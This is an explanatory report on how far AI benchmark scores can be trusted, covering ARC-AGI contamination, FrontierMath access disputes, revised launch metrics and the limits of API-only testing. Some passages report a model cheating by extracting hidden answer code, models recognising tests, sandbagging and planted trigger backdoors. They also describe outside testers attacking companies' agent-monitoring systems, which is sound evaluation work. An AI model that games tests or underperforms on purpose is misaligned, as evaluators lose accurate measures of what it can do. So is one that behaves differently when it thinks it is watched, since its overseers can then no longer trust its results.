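Scores on the older benchmarks are now so high that they leave little room for a gap between public and semi-private results. On ARC-AGI-1, ten of the releases since June scored 98.5%, and none scored higher. The best score on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles is GPT-6.2's 95.8%, equivalent to missing five of the 120. Even if GPT-6.2 solved every public puzzle, the resulting gap would not be significant at the usual 5% level, because five misses would all fall in the same set by chance about 6% of the time if the two sets were equally hard.

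The rule about narrowing also depends on public scores starting out higher, which the foundation expects only for ARC-AGI-1. It considers the two ARC-AGI-2 sets closely matched, so there should be little gap to narrow, and a leak would push the semi-private score above the public one. For ARC-AGI-3, it expects semi-private scores to start out higher, so a leak would widen the gap. A narrowing gap would more likely mean that models had overfitted to the public games.

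In the one clear example available, the public score was higher than the semi-private score, the opposite of what was expected for ARC-AGI-3. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that GPT-5.6 Sol, using the foundation's harness, scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones.

The 5.5-point gap has at least three possible explanations. The semi-private games may be harder, as the foundation wrote in April 2026. Sol may have been better prepared for the public games, which had been online for more than three months when it came out. The gap may also be due to chance, because with 25 games in one set and 55 in the other, the standard error of the difference could be as high as 7.7 points. One model's scores can't show which explanation is right. The foundation could settle whether the semi-private games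 are harder by publishing how often its human testers beat them, which would not reveal how the games work.

### A model that knew the colours

The best-known evidence of contamination in ARC is an excerpt in which Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta. Those are ARC's own colours, but the foundation's prompt had not mentioned any. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the model had not simply borrowed the more common numbering used in computer terminals, where 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan. *ARC Prize 2025*, whose four authors include the foundation's two founders and its president, concludes that ARC data must be represented in the model well enough for it to recognise the puzzles from the layout of the numbers alone.

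The paper also argues that a hidden test set can fail to reveal overfitting. Overfitting usually means that a model has memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones, which a hidden set catches. But reasoning models can now adapt what they know to somewhat different tasks, so a model with a lot of practice on the public puzzles will also do well on the hidden ones if the two sets are very similar. The researchers believe this is happening with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "accidentally or intentionally", but cannot tell which or measure how much it helps. They also regard the ability to adapt as real progress.

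The evidence supports the claim about exposure well. It does not suggest that Google had seen any hidden puzzles, because the colour code appears in public software and papers. It is also a single excerpt from one model, which could have learned the colours from reading about ARC without training on many puzzles.

Another result gives a rough idea of how much familiarity might matter. When Beger and colleagues replaced the usual numbers with unfamiliar symbols, GPT-5.2's score on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles fell by 14 points. The change removed only the familiar symbols, so the model could still use anything else it knew about such puzzles.

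CompressARC, a very small network with 76,000 parameters, has no training before it sees a puzzle, and it solves about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard in this year's contest. A model that small, without the usual general training on text, presumably knows little besides puzzles. The two systems also differ in size and design, so training can't explain the whole gap between their scores. Even so, a specialized model with almost no general knowledge seems able to solve more than a third of the puzzles.

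### A contest where the questions stay put

The foundation's yearly Kaggle competition partly controls for leakage. Entrants submit their whole program, including the model's weights, so it can run offline and no commercial provider sees the private tasks.

The contest also limits what entrants can gain from repeated attempts. In 2025, teams saw their scores on the semi-private puzzles during the competition, but the final ranking used the private ones. In 2026, 8,466 teams made 98,208 submissions across the ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 contests, almost 12 per team, so some would surely have picked a version that scored well by chance if the tasks with visible scores had also decided the prizes.

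Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won this year with 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The winning score in 2025 was 24%. Four teams passed 85% this year. Frieder describes another highly ranked entry, in which several copies of an open model worked in separate workspaces, each writing and testing a program for the puzzle's rule. A further step inspected their solutions and revised the answers. The entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, running on four modest graphics cards for twelve hours.

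These results mean that leakage isn't needed to explain high commercial scores. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the best verified commercial model on ARC-AGI-2, at 37.6%, almost 14 points ahead of the contest winner. Stored puzzles might have accounted for some of that lead. A year later, the best commercial score is GPT-6.2's 95.8% and the best offline score is 91.25%, a difference that could easily be chance. The offline programs run on limited hardware and are tested on puzzles that no API has seen.

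That still doesn't rule out the possibility that a particular commercial model had seen the puzzles. A company could have both a capable model and a copy of the puzzles, and its score would look much the same. The contest also doesn't measure the effect of practice with the format, because entrants had years of public puzzles to study and could generate as many imitations as they liked. The open models they started from may also have learned about ARC from the web, as Gemini apparently did.

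The control is weaker for ARC-AGI-3, where the winning offline score was 72.56% and the best commercial score is 100%. The commercial models' size, hardware and memory features may explain all of that gap, but the contest results don't rule out exposure to the games as a partial cause.

The contest could give the foundation a better way to detect leaks than the one it uses now. If a developer had trained an open model on leaked semi-private puzzles, entries built on that model should score higher on the semi-private set than on the private one. Entrants could also produce this gap by tuning on their semi-private scores during the contest, so the foundation would need to compare entries built on different models and look for a model whose entries consistently show a larger gap. It can't do this with closed models, because sending them the private set would expose it.

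### What it costs to replace a test

By December 2025, the foundation had been working mainly on ARC-AGI-3 for six months. It released the benchmark on 25 March 2026, after at least nine months of work. GPT-6 Astra came close to the maximum score 23 weeks later, though the best score on the Standard harness is still 81.2%. Releasing roughly one version a year is therefore too slow to keep a fresh test available for the best models.

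Human testing is a fairly small part of the cost. ARC Prize tested about 500 people, paying each $115 per session plus $5 per completed game. If each person attended one session and tried about nine games, the total was between $57,500 and $80,000. The 12 Astra runs cost at least four times as much at retail prices. The greater expense is probably the designers' time, especially since only 135 of the 414 candidate games tested on people made it into the benchmark.

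A cheaper approach would be for the foundation to divide 120 hidden puzzles into four batches of 30 and send out a new batch every three months, so that a leak would spoil only part of the set. But for a model that solves 75% of the puzzles, the standard error of its score would double from about 4 percentage points to 8, and models tested in different quarters would take different tests.

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, according to Faisal. It will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require solvers to come up with new ideas, not just apply known ones. If a task has many good solutions, leaked answers could be less useful, but scoring would also be harder because graders couldn't simply compare a reply with a correct grid.

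If the format is as new as that description suggests, the most trustworthy comparison will be among models that were already on sale before anyone outside the foundation saw the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are obvious candidates, and the foundation should test both on the day the benchmark launches, before their developers have time to practise.

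## How far do developers' own results agree with outside tests?

Developers' scores usually match outside results on simple tests. The largest gaps come from harder tests that developers and outside evaluators ran under different conditions. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI's scores for eight models differed from the developers' by less than three points. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's published score for o3 was two and a half times Epoch AI's.

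### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published GPQA Diamond score with its own. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 | +1.7 |
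| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 | −2.7 |

Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used another tester's figure that Mistral had endorsed. None of the eight differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that developers rarely overestimate their scores systematically. It found no evidence that developers had raised their scores by having a model answer each question many times and submitting the most common answer. Maverick's score held up reasonably well, even though Meta had entered a customised version of that model on the LMArena leaderboard.

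A test like this could easily miss a modest exaggeration. With a typical standard error of 2.7 points, a published score would have to differ from Epoch AI's by at least 5.3 points to count as significant. If a developer had inflated its score by three points, the difference would be that large only about one time in five.

Pooling the models gives a more sensitive test. The seven developer-reported scores average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, with a standard error of 1.0 if the errors are independent. By that calculation, the true average excess could be from zero to about three points.

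But a standard error of 1.0 points is probably too large. Epoch AI's standard errors mostly reflect luck in the choice of questions, which largely cancels out here because the developers used the same 198 questions. The table is consistent with this explanation. If the standard errors were right for this comparison, about a third of the differences should exceed one standard error, but none does. The spread of the seven differences suggests a standard error of about 0.4 points for their average. With that standard error, chance would produce an average difference of at least 1.1 points, in either direction, only about 2% of the time.

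Developers' scores may be slightly higher than outside scores for reasons other than chance, though seven models are too few to be confident. The gap could come from developers choosing favourable settings or from faults in outside runs, such as answers that Epoch AI's program failed to read. It is about two questions out of 198, which would hardly matter to a buyer.

The comparison covers only one model per developer, so it leaves out the ten-point gap that Epoch AI found for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also covers only one multiple-choice test, which requires no tools and only a simple harness. Good agreement on that test doesn't mean that developers' scores on long coding or mathematics tasks would match outside results as closely.

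### OpenAI's stake in FrontierMath

The FrontierMath test is much harder to reproduce. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model can run code while it works and submits its answer as a short program that a computer can check.

Epoch AI created the FrontierMath benchmark, and OpenAI paid for it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems and has access to them and their solutions, except for a holdout set. Epoch AI can test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

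Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about this arrangement. Epoch AI's contract required it to get OpenAI's permission before publicly naming OpenAI as a funder. Epoch AI asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented o3 in December. *bruce's Shortform* notes in a chronology that the version of the FrontierMath paper dated 20 December thanked OpenAI for its support. Epoch AI did not explain OpenAI's ownership and access until contributors and researchers raised concerns. It acknowledged that the contract would have allowed it to tell contributors earlier that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

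OpenAI had also agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally, according to Epoch AI's reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. In the same reply, Epoch AI cited a holdout set as an extra safeguard, but that set did not exist yet. When Epoch AI later described its plans for 50 holdout problems, it said OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

The economist Paul Romer objected to this plan in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, arguing that a proper holdout set would contain problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. His criticism is fair, because a company that has the problems but not the solutions can still hire mathematicians to solve them. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did so.

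### Why o3 scored 25% in one test and 10% in another

When OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024, it reported that the model could solve about 25% of FrontierMath. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI tested the released model, got about 10%, and published the result on 18 April 2025.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons for the difference. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, it may have used more computing power, and it tested on an earlier set of 180 problems instead of Epoch AI's 290. A fourth reason is that the o3 preview and the released o3 were different models.

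There is good evidence that computing power mattered. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, attributed the score of over 25% to aggressive use of computing at test time, according to Dataconomy's *A o3 da OpenAI reivindicou 25%* (2025). Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* points out that the results OpenAI published in December also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's later score. A careful reader could therefore have found a more realistic estimate, but the headline figure was 25%.

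Epoch AI's token limit may have lowered its result for o3. In November 2025, Epoch raised the limit tenfold, to a million tokens per problem, because models were increasingly running out. The limit was therefore about 100,000 tokens per problem when it tested o3 that April, counting both what the model read and what it wrote.

The change of problems probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Suppose the 290 problems included all 180 of the older ones. A model that solved 45 of the 180, or 25%, would score 15.5% on the larger set even if it failed all the other 110. To score 10%, it would also have to do worse on the older problems.

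OpenAI's access to the problems might also explain the 25%, but the evidence for this is weak. Epoch AI's larger set included many problems whose solutions OpenAI had, yet the released o3 solved only about 10% of the set, which suggests that it had not memorised many answers. This result provides little evidence about the preview, which OpenAI tested itself.

The most likely explanation is that the preview solved about a quarter of the older problems, using far more computing power than an ordinary customer's request uses. The claim misled people mainly because they took the score as a forecast of how the product would perform.

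### Access rules and scores now

By the time Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4, FrontierMath had a base set called Tiers 1–3, with 290 private problems, and a harder Tier 4, with 48. OpenAI had all the questions in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, along with the questions and solutions for 28 Tier 4 problems (Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). Epoch AI withheld the questions and solutions for the other 20 Tier 4 problems, which is closer to what Romer wanted, but those questions still pass through OpenAI's servers whenever Epoch AI tests an OpenAI model.

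Epoch AI compared how OpenAI's models did on the two groups. The GPT-5.2 Pro figures come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model and test | Problems whose solutions OpenAI has | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |

If OpenAI's access to solutions had helped, the models should have done better on the problems whose solutions it has than on the held-out problems. GPT-5.4 Pro did so on Tiers 1–3, but on Tier 4 both models did much worse on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. Epoch AI found that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps was statistically significant. The simplest explanation for the Tier 4 results is that the held-out problems are easier.

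A better check would be to give the same two groups of problems to models from companies without access to the answers. If Claude and Gemini also did better on the held-out Tier 4 problems, a difference in difficulty would explain the pattern. Access would be a more plausible explanation if OpenAI's models did unusually well compared with their rivals on the problems whose answers OpenAI has.

Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath in June 2026 after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. Model rankings hardly changed, but all scores rose (Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026)). Comparing developers' scores with outside scores could not have revealed these errors, because both sides would have marked the same correct answers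 wrong.

Claude Fable 5 led the new version at its launch, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Its developer, Anthropic, does not have OpenAI's access, so a model can evidently score this high without it. In September, OpenAI reported 97.6% on Tier 4 for GPT-6 Astra. Tier 4 now has only 41 private problems, so Astra missed one and Fable 5 missed five. Even if Astra solved every problem that Fable 5 did, a lead of four problems would not be statistically significant.

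### How accurate scores can mislead

A developer can give a false impression with correct figures, because it chooses which ones to publish. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected every benchmark that 11 major developers mentioned when announcing models in 2025. Their dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, covers 139 releases and 231 benchmarks.

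Of those benchmarks, 63% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in just one release. A few tests, such as GPQA Diamond and the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, were widely used. For most of the others, a reader could not compare the score with one in a rival's announcement. Companies also increasingly write the tests. Among people who wrote benchmarks published in 2025, 49% worked in industry and 33% in academia.

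Choosing which results to publish can make one of two equally good models look better. Suppose a developer compares two such models, one of them its own, on 20 benchmarks, and its model's lead varies by chance with a standard deviation of four points. If it publishes only the eight results most favorable to its model, that model will appear to lead by about 3.7 points on average. Anyone who reran those eight benchmarks with the same settings might still confirm every score.

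Benchmarking-Cultures-25 doesn't show how often this happens. Some of the variety has innocent causes, since the dataset includes image, audio and video models, which need different tests, and new benchmarks take time to spread. Baack and colleagues left out the longer technical documents that often accompany a release, where developers may report less flattering results.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, emphasizes favorable results without hiding a weaker one. Its opening paragraph features three benchmarks on which Astra scored between 98% and 100%. Further down, it lists Astra's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an outside index that combines several benchmarks. Astra scored 61.2, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 60.9 and below Claude Fable 5.1's 65.7. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this score, but a reader who stopped after the first paragraph would have a very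 different idea of how Astra compares with other models.

#### Tasks left out and extra attempts

Developers may also leave out tasks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of infrastructure problems. Epoch AI has left out 16 tasks for similar reasons. If a model solved 70% of the 477 tasks, its score on all 500 could be from 67% to 71%. This effect is small, but it is as large as many of the leads that companies advertise.

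The number of attempts can matter much more. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reported that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If each of Sol's attempts had an independent 55.9% chance of success, it would have solved about 96% of tasks within four. Readers therefore can't rely on the assumption of independence to convert a four-attempt score into a one-attempt score, so developers need to publish both, as OpenAI did here.

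Repeated attempts also raise scores only so far on FrontierMath. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the original version 32 times, and *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* concluded that further attempts would never bring the share of problems solved at least once to 50%.

OpenAI notes below its Astra results that each score is the highest at any reasoning effort. This is a reasonable way to show what a model can do, but the highest of several scores is partly due to luck, so comparing it with a rival's single published run favors OpenAI's model.

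#### Choosing the version of the model

Developers can also choose which version of a model to submit for testing, as Meta did with its experimental Llama 4 Maverick. Meta denied in 2025 that it had artificially boosted Llama 4's scores. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

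### Five metrics that changed after publication

OpenAI published its Astra announcement on 3 September 2026, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon with five of the metrics changed. Forlini found the changes by comparing archived copies of the page. The last column below comes from a later version of the page.

| Metric | Model | First version | Revised version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
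| Internal hallucination test (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78.0% | 87.8% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| ExploitBench, recent software flaws | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | GPT-6 Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| HealthBench Professional (medicine) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
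| | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

The first round of changes made Astra look better on hallucination, mathematics and coding, but reduced its lead in cybersecurity and medicine. OpenAI then reversed most of the changes, some of them in stages. For example, Fable 5.1's mathematics score was 83% on 4 September before it returned to 87.8%. In the later version, Astra's only remaining gain is 0.2 points in coding, while two Claude models have each gained more than a point in medicine.

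OpenAI told Forlini that scores often vary by a few percentage points with the model version, the harness and the run, and that it had made the fixes to give its best estimate of available performance. It said that the 11.5% cybersecurity score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. It first blamed the page's removal on a software bug, then on an internet outage, and finally said that it had withdrawn the page for an unrelated reason that it could not disclose.

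Some of the changes in score come from only a few tasks. Fable 5.1's drop of almost ten points in mathematics was a change of four problems out of 41. The fall in the hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2.0% is harder to judge because, as Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini, Astra's technical documentation didn't give the number of test items. With 200 items, the fall would be about four answers, which could easily be chance. With 10,000, it would be about 220, and OpenAI would have had to change something important about the test.

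In an earlier change, OpenAI raised Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score from 98.6% in a draft sent to journalists before the launch to 99.9% in the published version. The ARC Prize Foundation's runs with the Provider Adapter harness gave exactly these scores, 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. OpenAI may simply have replaced the maximum-effort result with the higher one, in which case neither score was an error.

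Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised that scores moved in the last days before a launch, because companies are still adjusting the model and the test. He wanted companies to say what had changed whenever they revise a score. Epoch AI already does this for FrontierMath in a public log. For example, it lists a fault in its grading program that it fixed in January 2026 and the models whose scores rose as a result. OpenAI could add a similar log to its announcements with very little effort.

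### What developers can do better

A developer's score can be more accurate than an outsider's because the developer knows how the model was trained, which prompts and tools suit it, and how much computing it needs. For example, OpenAI found that the ARC-AGI-3 harness was discarding Sol's reasoning between moves.

Developers also avoid many of the technical failures that outsiders face. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on the original Tier 4 problems in July 2025, 8 of the 48 requests failed because of network errors or timeouts, and Epoch AI generally counted such failures as wrong answers. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a published score of 2%. If all eight requests had gone through, it could have scored up to 19%.

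With GPT-5.2 Pro, the API timed out so often that Epoch AI entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website. The model scored 31%, above the previous record of 19%. If Epoch AI had relied on the faulty API run, it would probably have reported a much lower score.

Keeping test problems secure can also make outside testing harder. To protect the FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI tested DeepSeek-V3.2 through another company, Fireworks, instead of DeepSeek's own API. Fireworks returned so many errors that Epoch AI had to use a random sample of 100 problems, which made the score less precise. A developer testing on its own computers avoids both the security concern and the API errors.

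Developers can also test for months before release and fix what they find, although Epoch AI, an outside tester, got early access to GPT-5.4. Outsiders may also lack the money for expensive tests. xAI paid Epoch AI to test Grok 4 and supplied free computing, with no confidentiality agreement and no control over what Epoch AI published. Such payments make expensive tests possible but leave the tester partly dependent on the company.

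These advantages apply mostly to a developer's own models. OpenAI produced Claude's medical scores itself, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. When Fable 5.1 refused a question, OpenAI substituted an answer from the weaker Opus 5. Fable 5.1 scored 58.1%, below the older Fable 5's 60.9%, and the substitutions may be part of the reason. OpenAI had much less reason to look for a better set-up for Claude than for Astra, so its table is stronger evidence of Astra's abilities than of the size of Astra's lead over its rivals.

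## What can a public API not settle, and what other checks exist?

Outside testers can use a public API to confirm that a model has an ability much more easily than to show that it lacks one. If a model solves a fresh problem, it can solve such problems at least sometimes. But a failure may come from a poor prompt, a small budget or a safeguard, and a tester who sees only inputs and outputs often can't tell which. Some of the most capable models have no public API, so outsiders depend on early access, the law, or results they can check without the model.

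### Why a failure proves less than a success

Suppose a tester lets a model make 100 independent attempts to break into a practice computer, and every attempt fails. The model's true success rate could still be as high as the *p* that solves

(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05

which is about 3%. With a higher rate, at least one attempt would have succeeded in more than 95% of such tests. As a rule of thumb, *n* failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 3/*n*. An attacker whose model succeeds 3% of the time has a 95% chance of getting in at least once in the next 100 attempts, so even an unbroken run of failures doesn't rule out a dangerous model.

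This calculation accounts only for luck. It assumes that the tester has finished elicitation, the search for the prompts, tools and settings that bring out the model's best performance. Outside testers often have to stop before then. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings, and readers of the original score could not have known that the model could do so much better.

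*Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how the computing budget affects test results. It ran up to 12 leading models on seven benchmarks in fields such as software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity, giving them more tokens, summaries of long histories and repeated chances to submit an answer. Success rates rose by up to 25 percent, The Decoder reports, and the number of tokens a model needed grew with the time a human expert would take. A fixed budget therefore limits the length of task a model can finish, and testers usually most want to know about the longest tasks.

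AISI found that newer models gain the most from large budgets. A tester who keeps the same budget for years to be fair will therefore understate how much models have improved. However, part of the measured gain may come from an easier test, because some of the repeated attempts came with minimal feedback on whether the previous answer was right. A person with an unsolved problem doesn't always have that feedback.

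A tester can also run out of hard tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR concluded that these tasks could not show the upper limit of the model's abilities. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

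#### Three estimates from one set of runs

Cheating makes failures even harder to interpret. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the length of task Sol could complete with a 50% success rate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

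| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated task length | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

The upper end of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and nobody knows whether it could. Leaving those runs out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other models, so an independent tester with unusually good access still had to rely on the developer's figures.

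### What the replies leave out

The things OpenAI gave METR for that test are a good guide to what ordinary customers lack. They included Sol's raw reasoning, a set-up guide for OpenAI's own coding harness and a "railfree" version of the model, apparently one without the usual safeguards.

A model's written reasoning helps a tester distinguish a lucky guess from a worked solution, and an honest solution from one that exploits a loophole. It also carries the model's working memory, as the ARC-AGI-3 runs showed. But it is useful evidence only if the model has no reason to disguise it. METR therefore credits OpenAI for avoiding training that penalises the content of the reasoning, since a model penalised for writing down a bad intention might learn to leave it out.

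Safeguards can also make a model look less capable through a public API than it is. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, but only approved organisations can use Mythos. Suppose the model could solve 80% of a set of security tasks, but Fable's safeguards blocked 30% of all the tasks, regardless of difficulty. A tester using the public API would then measure a 56% success rate. That is the right figure for someone buying Fable, but a government that wants to know what would happen if the safeguards failed needs the 80% figure.

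#### When a model recognises a test

Models increasingly notice that they are being tested. METR saw Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and Anthropic looks for the same thing with tools that read a model's internal states. Drawing on Anthropic's published documentation, cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that in 43% of the behavioural test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and 32% for Claude Opus 5, these tools linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

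METR (2026) had raised a similar concern in March, in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought test awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible.

These findings concern how models behave, so they apply only partly to tests of what models can do. A model that recognises a mathematics test and tries harder has still solved the problems. Capability tests are more vulnerable to a model that deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (CMS, 2026) reports that AISI found models can sometimes do this when prompted to, which doesn't show that they do it unprompted. Because sandbagging would make a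 score too low, it is a much bigger problem for a claim that a model is harmless than for a developer's claim that its model is highly capable.

### The argument for looking inside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that outsiders need far more access than a public API provides. It classifies access by what a tester can see and do.

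| Access | What the tester gets | What the tester can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Run test sets, write attacks by hand |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Guide attacks with that information |
| White-box | The weights, the model's internal activity and the ability to retrain it | Calculate attacks, study the model's workings, look for dormant abilities |
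| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data and the developer's internal test results | Check the data and methods, choose tests that fill gaps |

A tester can try only a tiny, hand-picked fraction of a model's possible inputs, so they will probably miss a rare failure or one that somebody has planted behind a secret trigger phrase. A tester with an API also can't separate the parts of a system, so a refusal might come from the model or from a filter in front of it. A developer that knows the test can correct the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

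White-box access lets a tester calculate some of what an API user has to guess. A tester who has the weights can work out how each small change to the input would affect the output, and use that to search for the input most likely to make the model fail. Retraining a model on a few examples can bring back abilities that its developer tried to remove, so a tester who can retrain it can test whether an ability is missing or only suppressed.

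One of the paper's examples is flattery, in which a model adjusts its answers to the user's politics. Through an API, a tester can only compare many answers to users who say they are liberal or conservative. A tester with white-box access can also check whether the model's internal activity differs between the two groups. If a classifier trained on that activity couldn't tell them apart, the model would have no obvious basis for treating them differently. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect. A classifier might miss information that is present in a form it wasn't designed to detect.

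Access to training data would probably help most in checking the claims that developers make in launch announcements. The dispute over whether Claude Opus 5 was trained on games like those in ARC-AGI-3 remains unresolved because outsiders can only compare scores. An auditor who could search the training data for such games might settle it in a few days.

#### What black-box tests still achieve

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because queries produce evidence about the specific system, while documents describe what its developer intended. Testers don't need to know how a model works, so they can run the same test on very different models, which makes leaderboards possible. An API is also less likely to leak the model than stronger forms of access are.

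The paper overstates the case in calling the results of such audits "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. Wang and colleagues found that API scores were several points higher than chatbot scores, and the o3 that OpenAI released was not the model that had set the record. A model that recognises tests may also behave differently during them, which further weakens the guarantee.

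Otherwise the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since a minimum can be necessary without being sufficient. Which paper applies depends on the claim being checked. Success on fresh tasks through an API is enough to support "this model can solve hard physics problems". But a claim such as "this model can't help build a weapon" covers every possible input, so no number of queries can establish it without further assumptions.

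Testers with only black-box access can also get some of the benefits of white-box methods by computing attacks on an open-weight model and then trying them on closed ones. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way.

#### Access without handing over the weights

Developers reasonably worry that deeper access could leak their models or trade secrets, and attackers target evaluators too. METR disclosed in an August 2026 post, listed in its *Updates*, that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

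Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the risk. A special API could run an auditor's white-box analysis on the developer's servers and return only the results. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock version of the model, then submit them to run on the real one. They could also work at the developer's offices, as more than 300 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites.

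Something like the office arrangement now exists, but for testing how companies monitor their AI agents rather than what their models can do. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and METR published the results in March 2026. An employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later did the same at OpenAI. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies. These exercises suggest that a developer can let outsiders work on sensitive systems for weeks.

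### Early access, and who controls the report

When a developer announces a model that the public can't use, an outsider's best chance of testing it is to be invited. METR gets more of these invitations than most outsiders. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models since 2023, 12 of which were partnerships with the developer. The other three covered open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen. METR accepts no payment for this work, but companies give it access and free tokens.

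The terms have varied a good deal, even within 2026.

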